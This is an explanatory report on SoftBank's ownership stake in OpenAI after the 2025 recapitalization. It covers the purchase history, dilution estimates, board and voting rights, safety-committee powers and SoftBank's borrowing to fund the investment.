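# SoftBank's 11 percent stake in OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalization

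## What SoftBank owns and how it acquired it

SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology investor that Masayoshi Son runs, owned about 11% of OpenAI on 26 December 2025 and about 13% after a further payment on 1 October 2026. *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), the notice SoftBank Group issued when it finished paying for a deal signed in March 2025, is the source of the first figure. SoftBank holds its shares in OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's models, through one of its investment funds, SoftBank Vision Fund 2. It has no stake in the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, since a nonprofit has no shareholders.

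### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for research on a larger scale, as OpenAI's *Our structure* recounts. Investors in the subsidiary got a right to part of its profits, up to a ceiling, rather than normal shares. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone back to the nonprofit. An investor with an original holding of $10 million could thus have collected up to $1 billion.

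The recapitalization of 28 October 2025 ended this arrangement. A recapitalization changes the kinds of claims people hold on a company without selling the company. OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary equity, which has no cap on its value. It also turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. The PBC's stated benefit is the nonprofit's mission.

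The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and stayed in control, OpenAI's board chair Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. It holds control through a special class of shares, Class N stock, rather than through the size of its holding. In place of its old claim on profits above the caps, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group and a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware chose not to oppose the plan, Fortune reported, and a new agreement with Microsoft lifted a 2019 limit on OpenAI's fundraising.

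Under the March 2025 agreement, SoftBank had been buying "convertible interest rights", claims that would become shares only once OpenAI had recapitalized. The size of SoftBank's December payment also depended on the recapitalization.

### Who owned what in October 2025

At the close of the recapitalization, OpenAI said the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%, which OpenAI's joint statement with Microsoft valued at about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). Current and former employees and other investors, including SoftBank, held the remaining 47%. OpenAI did not give a separate figure for SoftBank. Both valuations imply that the company was worth about $500 billion, which makes SoftBank's 11% worth about $55 billion.

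SoftBank's accounts also imply a stake of about 11%. SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2026) reports that its OpenAI holding was worth $54.4 billion on 31 December 2025, which is 10.9% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. By 31 March 2026 the holding's value had risen by almost half, to $79.6 billion, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had by then agreed to sell new shares at a $730 billion valuation, and $79.6 billion is again 10.9% of that.

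The official percentages, at least for Microsoft, are on an "as-converted diluted" basis. "As-converted" means counting preferred shares as the common stock they would become. SoftBank holds preferred shares, which convert automatically if OpenAI goes public. "Diluted" means also counting shares the company has committed to issue, typically to employees, but has not yet issued. A stake measured this way is usually smaller than the same holder's share of the stock already issued. OpenAI says its count includes employees, investors and the Foundation. The count seems to exclude the Foundation's warrant, which OpenAI lists as an addition to the Foundation's 26% and says does not dilute anyone today. SoftBank does not give the basis for its 11%, but the match with the $500 billion valuation suggests that it uses the same basis.

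(OpenAI also describes all holders as now owning "the same type of traditional stock". That is a loose description if SoftBank's shares are preferred.)

SoftBank's 11% is hard to compare with the October figures of 26% and 27% because on 28 October SoftBank had not yet paid the $22.5 billion due in December. If the October split excluded the shares bought with that payment, issuing them must have reduced every other holder's percentage, and the October figures were out of date by New Year.

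The October split very probably included the shares SoftBank had yet to pay for, judging by Microsoft's stake. OpenAI has not said so explicitly, but it did say that Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the recent funding rounds, against 27% with them. The March 2025 deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before any new money came in. Investors had paid in $10 billion under that deal by October, which would have cut Microsoft's stake only to 31.3% (32.5 × 260/270). The whole round, which eventually came to $41 billion, would have cut it to 28.1% (32.5 × 260/301). The last percentage point may come from another round or from new employee shares. If the split had left out the unpaid shares, the December closing would have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 23% and Microsoft's to about 24%.

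### The purchases, and a missing $2.4 billion

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024 and had spent $2.2 billion by the following spring, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The announcement, dated 31 March 2025, described the main deal, an investment of up to $40 billion at a "pre-money" valuation of $260 billion, which is the agreed value of the company before the new cash. Press accounts often give the valuation as $300 billion because they include the $40 billion. SoftBank planned from the start to pass $10 billion of the investment on to other investors and put in $30 billion itself. It paid $7.5 billion at the first closing in April 2025 and $22.5 billion at the second on 26 December.

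These payments and the early $2.2 billion add up to $32.2 billion. But SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), which announced the company's next investment, gives its total up to then as $34.6 billion.

SoftBank Group's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2025), an investor presentation from that November, explains most of the difference. It lists two purchases separate from the two closings, $1.05 billion in August 2025 and $1.45 billion in October, which bring the sum to $34.7 billion. The remaining $0.1 billion could be rounding or a minor sale, since SoftBank describes its total as "net of disposals".

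| Date | SoftBank's payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| April 2025 (first closing) | $7.5 billion | $9.7 billion |
| August 2025 | $1.05 billion | $10.75 billion |
| October 2025 | $1.45 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 26 December 2025 (second closing) | $22.5 billion | $34.7 billion (SoftBank reports $34.6 billion) |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $44.6 billion |
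| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $54.6 billion |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $64.6 billion |

*Totals from 2026 onward start from SoftBank's reported $34.6 billion.*

SoftBank spent $34.6 billion, but OpenAI probably received somewhat less, because some of the money appears to have bought shares from employees. A Reuters report on Zawya cited a source who said that SoftBank was one of several investors buying $6.6 billion of shares from OpenAI employees in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. SoftBank has not named the sellers in its own $1.45 billion purchase that month, but given the timing, it was probably part of that sale. Some of SoftBank's earlier spending may also have gone to employees, since its holdings at the end of September already included what it called "employee vehicle units", apparently interests in an entity that holds employees' shares.

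SoftBank also paid much more per share in October than in December, because it had fixed the price of the second closing in March, at the $260 billion valuation. It therefore paid roughly half the going rate for most of its stake, and the holding, which cost $34.6 billion, was worth $54.4 billion five days after the final payment.

SoftBank supplied $30 billion of the $41 billion investment, and co-investors supplied the other $11 billion. Fortune (2025) named Microsoft and the investment firm Coatue Management among the co-investors. Many press reports, including Kumaresan's (2026) *SoftBank Reportedly Closes $40 Billion OpenAI Investment*, credit SoftBank with a larger sum, which is an easy mistake because it initially signed for the full $40 billion. An amendment of 4 August 2025 later raised the ceiling to $41 billion and reserved the extra $1 billion for co-investors. SoftBank paid $8.5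 billion at the first closing and later passed $1 billion of that on to co-investors, which left the $7.5 billion reported in its releases.

The 11% stake covers only SoftBank's own investment. Its $30 billion is just under 10% of OpenAI's $301 billion valuation after all the new investment, and its smaller purchases plausibly account for the rest. If SoftBank had invested the entire $41 billion itself, its stake would have been between 14% and 15%.

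### The 2026 purchase and the latest stakes

On 27 February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal payments, this time at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) record that the first two payments went through on schedule. SoftBank borrowed the money for both. The evidence for the third payment, due on 1 October, is in SoftBank's November results. *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 观点新媒体, reported $54.6 billion invested by the end of September and $64.6 billion in all.

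SoftBank's estimate of about 13% comes from the February announcement, which forecast its stake after all three payments were complete. The forecast holds up reasonably well. In 2025, $30 billion bought SoftBank about 10% of OpenAI. The same amount bought far less in 2026 because the price had nearly tripled, and purchases by other investors at the same time diluted the shares SoftBank already had.

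The change in SoftBank's stake depends on the size of the whole round. The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026) described a table of OpenAI's shareholders circulating in April 2026, which listed $122 billion of new money and a valuation of $852 billion after the round. The table was labeled "estimated/reconstructed", so its entries for individual holders deserve little weight. But its two totals fit SoftBank's official figure, since $852 billion minus $122 billion is $730 billion. On those numbers, the round dilutes SoftBank's 11% to 9.4%, and its new $30 billion investment adds 3.5 percentage points, for a total just under 13%.

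If the other two large holders bought no shares in the round, the same calculation puts the Foundation's stake at about 22%, down from 26%, and Microsoft's at about 23%, down from 27%. These are rough estimates, and any other new shares would change them.

| Holder | Last disclosed stake | Date of that figure | After 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% | 28 October 2025 | Not disclosed (about 23% by calculation) |
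| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 28 October 2025 | Not disclosed (about 22% by calculation) |
| SoftBank | about 11% | 26 December 2025 | About 13% (SoftBank's forecast of February 2026) |

SoftBank's 13% is therefore not comparable with the 26% and 27% of a year earlier. On the calculated figures, SoftBank was still the smallest of the three holders in October 2026, but the gap between its stake and the Foundation's had narrowed from 15 percentage points to about nine.

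## What the governing documents let SoftBank decide

Only the Foundation can appoint directors to OpenAI Group's board, through its Class N stock, so SoftBank cannot appoint any, however many ordinary shares it buys. SoftBank probably has a vote on removing directors, and its stake is just large enough to affect the result if other investors ever oppose the Foundation. Otherwise, SoftBank has the normal legal rights of a large stockholder in a Delaware company, and neither company has disclosed any special rights.

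Most of the rules are in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which created the company under Delaware law on 28 October 2025. Others are in commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not oppose the recapitalization. The attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract with the nonprofit, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. SoftBank did not sign it and cannot waive its terms.

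SoftBank committed its money before OpenAI had settled on this arrangement. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake, a charitable program and no control over the business, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) recounts. That plan still stood when SoftBank signed in March 2025, and SoftBank would presumably have helped elect the board under it. SoftBank had some warning that the plan might change, since Nolan (2025) had reported a month earlier, in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover by Elon Musk.

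### Appointing and removing directors

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds Class N stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) correctly reported that the nonprofit had kept the power to name and remove directors, but this is easy to misread as an exclusive power.

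Stockholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, describes this rule in its summary of the certificate's Article V. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI Group had nine voting directors in September 2026, so these stockholders could remove at most three a year. The Foundation would choose each replacement.

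If every share carries one vote and everyone votes, investors who want to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep need 66.7% of all votes without the Foundation's support.

| | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 22.3% (estimate) |
| SoftBank | 11% | 13% (forecast) |
| Everyone except the Foundation | 74% | 77.7% |
| Everyone except the Foundation and SoftBank | 63% | 64.7% |
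| Votes needed to remove a director | 66.7% | 66.7% |

*The Foundation's 2026 figure is from Not For Private Gain (2026), which assumes that all $122 billion raised that year bought new shares.*

On both dates the investors would fall short without SoftBank. SoftBank can therefore block the removal of a director whom the Foundation supports if it refuses to join the other investors. It cannot block a removal by the Foundation, which needs no stockholder vote. It also cannot remove a director by itself. Even with Microsoft's 27%, SoftBank would have had only 38% of the votes in December 2025, and the two would have needed about four-fifths of the remaining shares outside the Foundation.

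SoftBank's second $30 billion investment seems to have preserved this blocking position. Had others bought those shares, SoftBank's stake would have fallen to about 9.4%, and investors other than SoftBank and the Foundation would have held 68.3%, enough to remove a director. The Foundation and SoftBank together hold about 35.3% and need more than a third to block a removal. They would fall below that threshold if OpenAI Group issued new shares equal to 6% of the enlarged company and neither of them bought any.

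The biggest uncertainty is whether SoftBank's shares vote at all. In American startups, preferred shares like SoftBank's usually vote alongside common stock as if already converted, but neither the attorney-general agreements nor Not For Private Gain's summary settles whether they do at OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to create shares that vote on the election of directors, except for certain issues of Class B common stock. The exception would otherwise be pointless, which suggests that Class B, a different class from SoftBank's, has some such vote. Since the Foundation alone appoints directors, that vote may be on removing them, or it may take effect only if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock.

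If preferred shares do not vote, SoftBank has no say in removals, and the Foundation has more than 26% of the vote. If non-voting shares made up more than 22% of the company, the Foundation would have over one third of the vote, enough to block a removal alone. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares, but these are the most the company may issue, and we cannot tell from them how the votes divide.

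The other assumptions matter less. The published percentages include unissued shares, which nobody can vote. Excluding them would raise the Foundation's and SoftBank's shares of the vote and so strengthen the block. Low employee turnout would not weaken it.

Stockholders have no direct vote on who runs the company. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter, and its article describes expert evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. With eight such directors in September 2026, dismissal would take six votes. This detail is uncertain because the newsletter's own count of the allies Sam Altman would need does not quite fit the rule. The Foundation, unlike SoftBank, could get around the bylaw by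 replacing directors.

### What needs the Foundation's consent

Winning over the rest of the stockholders would not be enough to change the company's purpose or sell it. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval, under the California Attorney General's memorandum, to:

- change the mission stated in the certificate
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
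- create new stock that votes on electing directors, apart from the Class B exception
- amend the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder
- amend its corporate governance guidelines

The Foundation must also give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The notice gives the state's lawyers three weeks to go to court, but no veto. They can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

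OpenAI Group's board can set prices, borrow, sign computing contracts and sell new shares without asking the Foundation, so long as those shares carry no vote in electing directors. SoftBank has no disclosed veto over these decisions either, but the directors must by law take its financial interests into account.

### Safety decisions and everything else

Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the balancing duty of a PBC's directors also covers the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI Group's certificate replaces that duty on "safety and security issues", where directors may consider only the mission. When they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, they may not count what a delay would cost SoftBank.

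On other matters, such as pricing, the cost to SoftBank counts. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with the public's. The boundary is hard to draw because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". For example, a decision to spend less on testing could be a budget matter or a safety matter, and SoftBank's interests count only if it is a budget matter.

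The same problem affects a promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that predates the recapitalization. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Keeping that promise could destroy much of the value of SoftBank's stake. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. But the promise is not in the certificate, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally. Directors deciding whether to keep the promise would have to ignore SoftBank's loss if they treated this as a safety decision, but weigh it if they treated it as business strategy.

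The Safety and Security Committee gives the Foundation more direct control over safety. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, so OpenAI Group's stockholders do not vote on its members. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California Attorney General's memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

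On paper these are strong powers, but their limits are unclear. The committee's authority depends partly on a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not released. The contract with OpenAI Group is also secret, and Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not confirmed the contract was still in force. The memorandum explicitly mentions halting releases but not halting a model's training or internal use, although the approval right may extend to both.

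SoftBank can also sue to enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 of the Delaware statute gives this right to stockholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's shares. At OpenAI Group's $852 billion valuation, 2% is about $17 billion of stock. Few holders have that much, and SoftBank has several times as much. It could claim that directors had neglected its financial interests or the mission. It would probably lose in either case, since section 365 protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A suit over a safety decision would also face the mission-only rule. The right to sue is therefore more useful to SoftBank for getting directors to listen than for overruling them.

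### No disclosed seat or veto

SoftBank does not appear to be represented on OpenAI's board, although Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that investors who directly receive a share of OpenAI's profits now sit on it. OpenAI does not link any of its directors to SoftBank, and neither do the announcements of the three people who joined its boards in 2026. The only observers OpenAI has named on OpenAI Group's board are directors of the Foundation. The attorney-general agreements mention no board seat, observer, information right or veto for SoftBank.

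SoftBank may still have private rights, since large investors in private companies often negotiate regular financial reports or a veto over certain transactions in confidential stockholder agreements. Delaware law also gives it some rights. Any stockholder can ask to inspect certain records for a proper purpose, and a PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Each class of stock votes separately on amendments that would harm its rights, so preferred holders as a group could reject a change that made their shares worse.

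SoftBank's accounts do not show whether it has influence over OpenAI. It carries the stake at fair value, which means it regularly re-estimates what the shares are worth and records the change as a gain or loss. A company with "significant influence" over another business usually records its share of that business's profits instead. But the international standard, IAS 28, lets investment funds use fair value even for companies they influence, and SoftBank holds its shares through a fund.

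### The overlapping boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so if the Foundation voted on replacing that board, most of the voters would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

Not For Private Gain considers the overlap between the two boards the main weakness in the Foundation's control. The directors owe duties to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but as directors of OpenAI Group they must usually weigh stockholders' interests too. The campaign argues that even conscientious people would struggle to keep the roles apart, and that if they became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors would be "effectively meaningless". OpenAI replies that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This is a fair point about coordination,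 since two separate boards could deadlock, but it does not address directors' loyalty when the mission and commercial success conflict.

The attorney-general agreements reduce the problem a little. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and within a year of the recapitalization, one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, so his appointment fits Delaware's summary, which requires at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's wording refers to one "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board. That could mean someone who was already a director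 in October 2025, but Christiano's appointment achieves the same separation.

The independence of the shared directors is also open to question. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY to both boards. Both companies are OpenAI customers. The Foundation had ten directors before Christiano joined, and Not For Private Gain counted six of them as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, though none of the ties it describes is to SoftBank.

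Weak control by the Foundation would not by itself give SoftBank more votes. Investors would find it just as hard to remove directors whose first loyalty was to the company, and Not For Private Gain points out that the Class N powers might then mainly protect those directors from the largest stockholders. SoftBank would gain only so far as the directors wanted what it wants. They might, because the Foundation's own wealth, including its warrant, depends on OpenAI's share price. Olson (2026), in the opinion column *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, argues that the current nonprofit board is pressing the company harder for investor returns.

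Investors have also prevailed over OpenAI's board without any voting power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, which they had the right to do, but within days he was back and directors had resigned. Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, while Olson attributes it to a staff revolt. Both probably contributed. Microsoft could not appoint the nonprofit's directors, but OpenAI depended on its money and computing power.

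### After a public listing

The Class N rights would probably survive if OpenAI went public. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, they last as long as the Foundation holds the stock, and no clause ends them at a listing. Companies often rewrite their certificates when they list, but a rewrite that harmed the Foundation as Class N holder would need its approval and advance notice to the states, so investors could not remove the rights without the Foundation's consent.

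ABC News reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had submitted preliminary listing documents, which are not public (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights will continue, but OpenAI has not publicly done so.

SoftBank's formal position could weaken. Its preferred shares would lose any extra rights on conversion, and a large enough sale of new shares would end its ability to block removals alongside the Foundation. Its right to sue would also become much less exclusive, because once a PBC is listed on a national exchange, Delaware lets stockholders enforce the balancing duty if they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less.

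## How SoftBank's money and debts press OpenAI to earn

SoftBank had its clearest leverage over OpenAI before it paid for most of its shares. In the March 2025 agreement, it made $20 billion of funding depend on a change in how OpenAI divided its profits, and OpenAI made the change two months before the deadline. That leverage ended once SoftBank had paid. SoftBank still has strong reasons to want OpenAI to earn more and go public at a high price, partly because it borrowed so much to buy the stake, but it has no disclosed way to force either.

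### The $20 billion condition

SoftBank Group announced that, under the agreement, the second closing would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 (or, in certain circumstances, early 2026), and $10 billion if it did not. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits. OpenAI's included the old caps on investors' returns.

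Including the $10 billion first closing, OpenAI stood to raise $40 billion if it completed the recapitalization by the deadline and $20 billion if it didn't. Some of the extra $20 billion came from co-investors. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, SoftBank would have owed all of the remaining $10 billion itself. Because OpenAI met it, SoftBank paid $22.5 billion instead, about $12.5 billion more of its own money.

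The published condition concerned profit rights and did not require the nonprofit to give up control. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still paid in full that December. Either the contract never required a change of control or SoftBank chose not to insist on one.

OpenAI had published a restructuring plan in December 2024, three months before the deal, so removing the caps was not entirely SoftBank's idea. SoftBank set a deadline for a change OpenAI already wanted and made it expensive to miss. This may have helped the attorneys general in their negotiations with OpenAI, which needed an answer by the end of the year.

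SoftBank disclosed no similar condition for its 2026 follow-on investment, only "customary closing conditions", and has now paid that in full too. It could still refuse to join a future funding round, but OpenAI now depends on it less. SoftBank supplied nearly three-quarters of the $41 billion raised under the 2025 deal and only about a quarter of the $122 billion raised in 2026, when Amazon and Nvidia were the other main investors, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026).

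### The share terms and the break-even point

SoftBank's 2025 shares carry a "1x liquidation preference". If someone buys OpenAI Group or the company is wound up, SoftBank can take back what it paid before common stockholders receive anything. If OpenAI were sold for $200 billion, an 11% share would be $22 billion, but SoftBank would be entitled to the $30 billion it invested under the March 2025 agreement, provided enough remained after creditors and any higher-ranking investors were paid. In announcing its 2026 purchase, SoftBank described those shares as preferred but did not mention a liquidation preference.

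The protection disappears if OpenAI goes public, because the preferred shares then convert into common stock. In exchange, SoftBank gets shares it can sell on the market, probably after the usual lock-up of a few months. Whether SoftBank wants an early listing may therefore depend on the price, although it is commonly assumed to want one as soon as possible. A high price would suit it very well, but at a low price it would lose the preference when it would be useful.

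SoftBank Group disclosed that the 2026 agreement also allowed for earlier payment dates if OpenAI went public. That clause mainly helped OpenAI, which would have received up to $20 billion a few months sooner, while SoftBank would have had less time to find the cash. SoftBank made both later payments on their original dates, so the clause no longer matters.

How much does OpenAI have to be worth for SoftBank to get its money back? A simple estimate divides what SoftBank spent by the fraction of the company it owns:

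| | Spent | Stake | Break-even value of OpenAI | Valuation in the 2026 round | Fall that would erase the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 purchase | $34.6 billion | 11% | about $315 billion | $730 billion (before new money) | 57% |
| After the 2026 purchase | $64.6 billion | 13% | about $497 billion | $852 billion (after new money) | 42% |

SoftBank thus raised its break-even point by more than half to add two percentage points to its stake. The estimate leaves out taxes, the liquidation preference and any later dilution. It also leaves out interest, which matters because SoftBank borrowed so much. The euro bonds that SoftBank Group sold in April 2026, partly to repay borrowing for OpenAI, pay between 6.375% and 7.375% a year. At 7%, borrowing $30 billion costs $2.1 billion a year, which adds about $16 billion to the break-even value for each year SoftBank waits to sell.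 The disclosed share terms include no dividend, so SoftBank has to pay that interest from other sources until it can sell shares.

### How SoftBank borrowed the money

SoftBank has relied on debt from the beginning. It expected to borrow its share of the April 2025 payment from Mizuho Bank and other lenders. In October 2025 it also sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

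For the 2026 purchase, SoftBank arranged a bridge facility, a short-term loan meant to cover a gap until longer-term money arrives. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists a loan of up to $40 billion from five American and Japanese banks, without collateral and due on 25 March 2027. The Next Web (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank in the same week as the loan agreement, because it worried that the size of the OpenAI exposure could hurt SoftBank's liquidity, its ability to find cash when needed.

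The March 2027 deadline no longer applies. SoftBank had drawn $30 billion and still owed $25.9 billion when it decided to repay the whole balance on 15 September 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). By November it had also cancelled the facility, the Chinese financial news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

But SoftBank seems to have replaced most of this debt with other debt:

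| Borrowing | Amount | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Loan tied to OpenAI shares, August 2026 | $10 billion | May require more cash collateral or early repayment |
| Bank loan, September 2026 | $11.87 billion | Two years, from around 20 banks |
| High-yield bonds, September 2026 | $11.1 billion | Funded the last $10 billion payment to OpenAI |

The new borrowing adds up to about $33 billion. In the same few weeks, SoftBank needed $35.9 billion to repay the bridge loan and make its last payment to OpenAI. The borrowing would cover more than 90 percent of that, although SoftBank has not specified a use for every loan.

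The August loan is the most closely tied to OpenAI's value. Lenders were wary at first. After an earlier version stalled, SoftBank reopened talks in July and offered a corporate guarantee, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). A guarantee lets banks pursue SoftBank itself for repayment instead of relying only on shares that have no public market. According to a news feed on the brokerage site Webull, the completed loan is secured by the OpenAI shares and could require additional cash collateral or early repayment. Such terms normally take effect when the shares lose value. It is less certain that SoftBank formally pledged the shares, since lenders can tie a loan's terms to a share price without a pledge. In a default, a pledge could let the banks claim the shares or the proceeds from selling them.

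The September bank loan seems to be a larger version of the loan that Outlook Business' *softbanks openai bet triggers fresh 10 bn funding push* described when SoftBank was still seeking $10 billion. The proposed interest rate was about 2.75 percentage points above a standard US overnight rate. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reported a final size of $11.9 billion and a two-year term, so SoftBank must repay or refinance the loan by about September 2028. A public listing before then would make that much easier.

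These lenders have no claim on OpenAI, even if SoftBank cannot repay them. But OpenAI could be harmed indirectly. SoftBank might have to sell shares at a bad moment, which could push down the price and make it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

### Gains on paper, and a quarterly loss

OpenAI has made SoftBank a lot of money, though so far mostly on paper. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) shows that its Vision Funds gained ¥6.6 trillion ($41.5 billion) in the year to March 2026, and that net income for SoftBank's shareholders was ¥5 trillion. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) attributed the final quarter's jump in profit to OpenAI and noted that gains elsewhere were lackluster. Over the full year, interest-bearing debt at SoftBank and its subsidiaries rose from ¥18 trillion to ¥24.7 trillion.

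Since then the gains on OpenAI appear to have stopped. At the end of March the holding was worth $45 billion more than it had cost. By the end of September SoftBank had invested another $20 billion, and at the price of the 2026 round the holding would have been worth $99.6 billion, still $45 billion more than its cost. SoftBank books a gain only when its estimate of the share price rises, which for a private company usually requires a new funding round, a sale of existing shares or a listing. SoftBank therefore has a reason to want one of these to set a higher price soon, even if it has no plans to sell.

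SoftBank's other investments filled the gap only briefly. Intel and ByteDance produced most of its investment gains from April to June, according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026), a machine transcript of SoftBank's August results presentation. From July to September, SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion ($7.02 billion), its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a profit of ¥129 billion, 观点新媒体 reported. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) linked the loss to falling valuations at companies such as the retailer Coupang and to $3.7 billion of charges on power equipment for American data centers, so this evidence does not justify blaming OpenAI.

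SoftBank is under pressure but does not look desperate. It aims to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its investments in normal times, and below 35% in an emergency. In June 2026 the ratio was 13%. Its net asset value (investments minus net debt) was ¥72.3 trillion, which implies investments of about ¥83 trillion and net debt of about ¥11 trillion. If its OpenAI shares had become worthless then, the ratio would have risen to only about 16%.

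By August, falling markets had cut net asset value to about ¥58.3 trillion. If we use that figure and add the last two OpenAI payments to the debt, a total loss on OpenAI would bring the ratio to roughly 25%. That estimate is probably too low, because whatever ruined OpenAI would presumably hurt SoftBank's other AI investments as well. The ratio is also a poor guide to whether SoftBank would have enough cash when a loan came due.

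### Data centers, sales and superintelligence

SoftBank also stands to make money from what OpenAI spends. In January 2025 the two companies announced the Stargate Project, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years building data centers for OpenAI in the United States. As a landlord, SoftBank would collect rent from OpenAI whether or not OpenAI made a profit. SoftBank also controls Arm, which designs processors used in data centers. At the August presentation, SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that building AI infrastructure would speed up AI models and help Arm grow.

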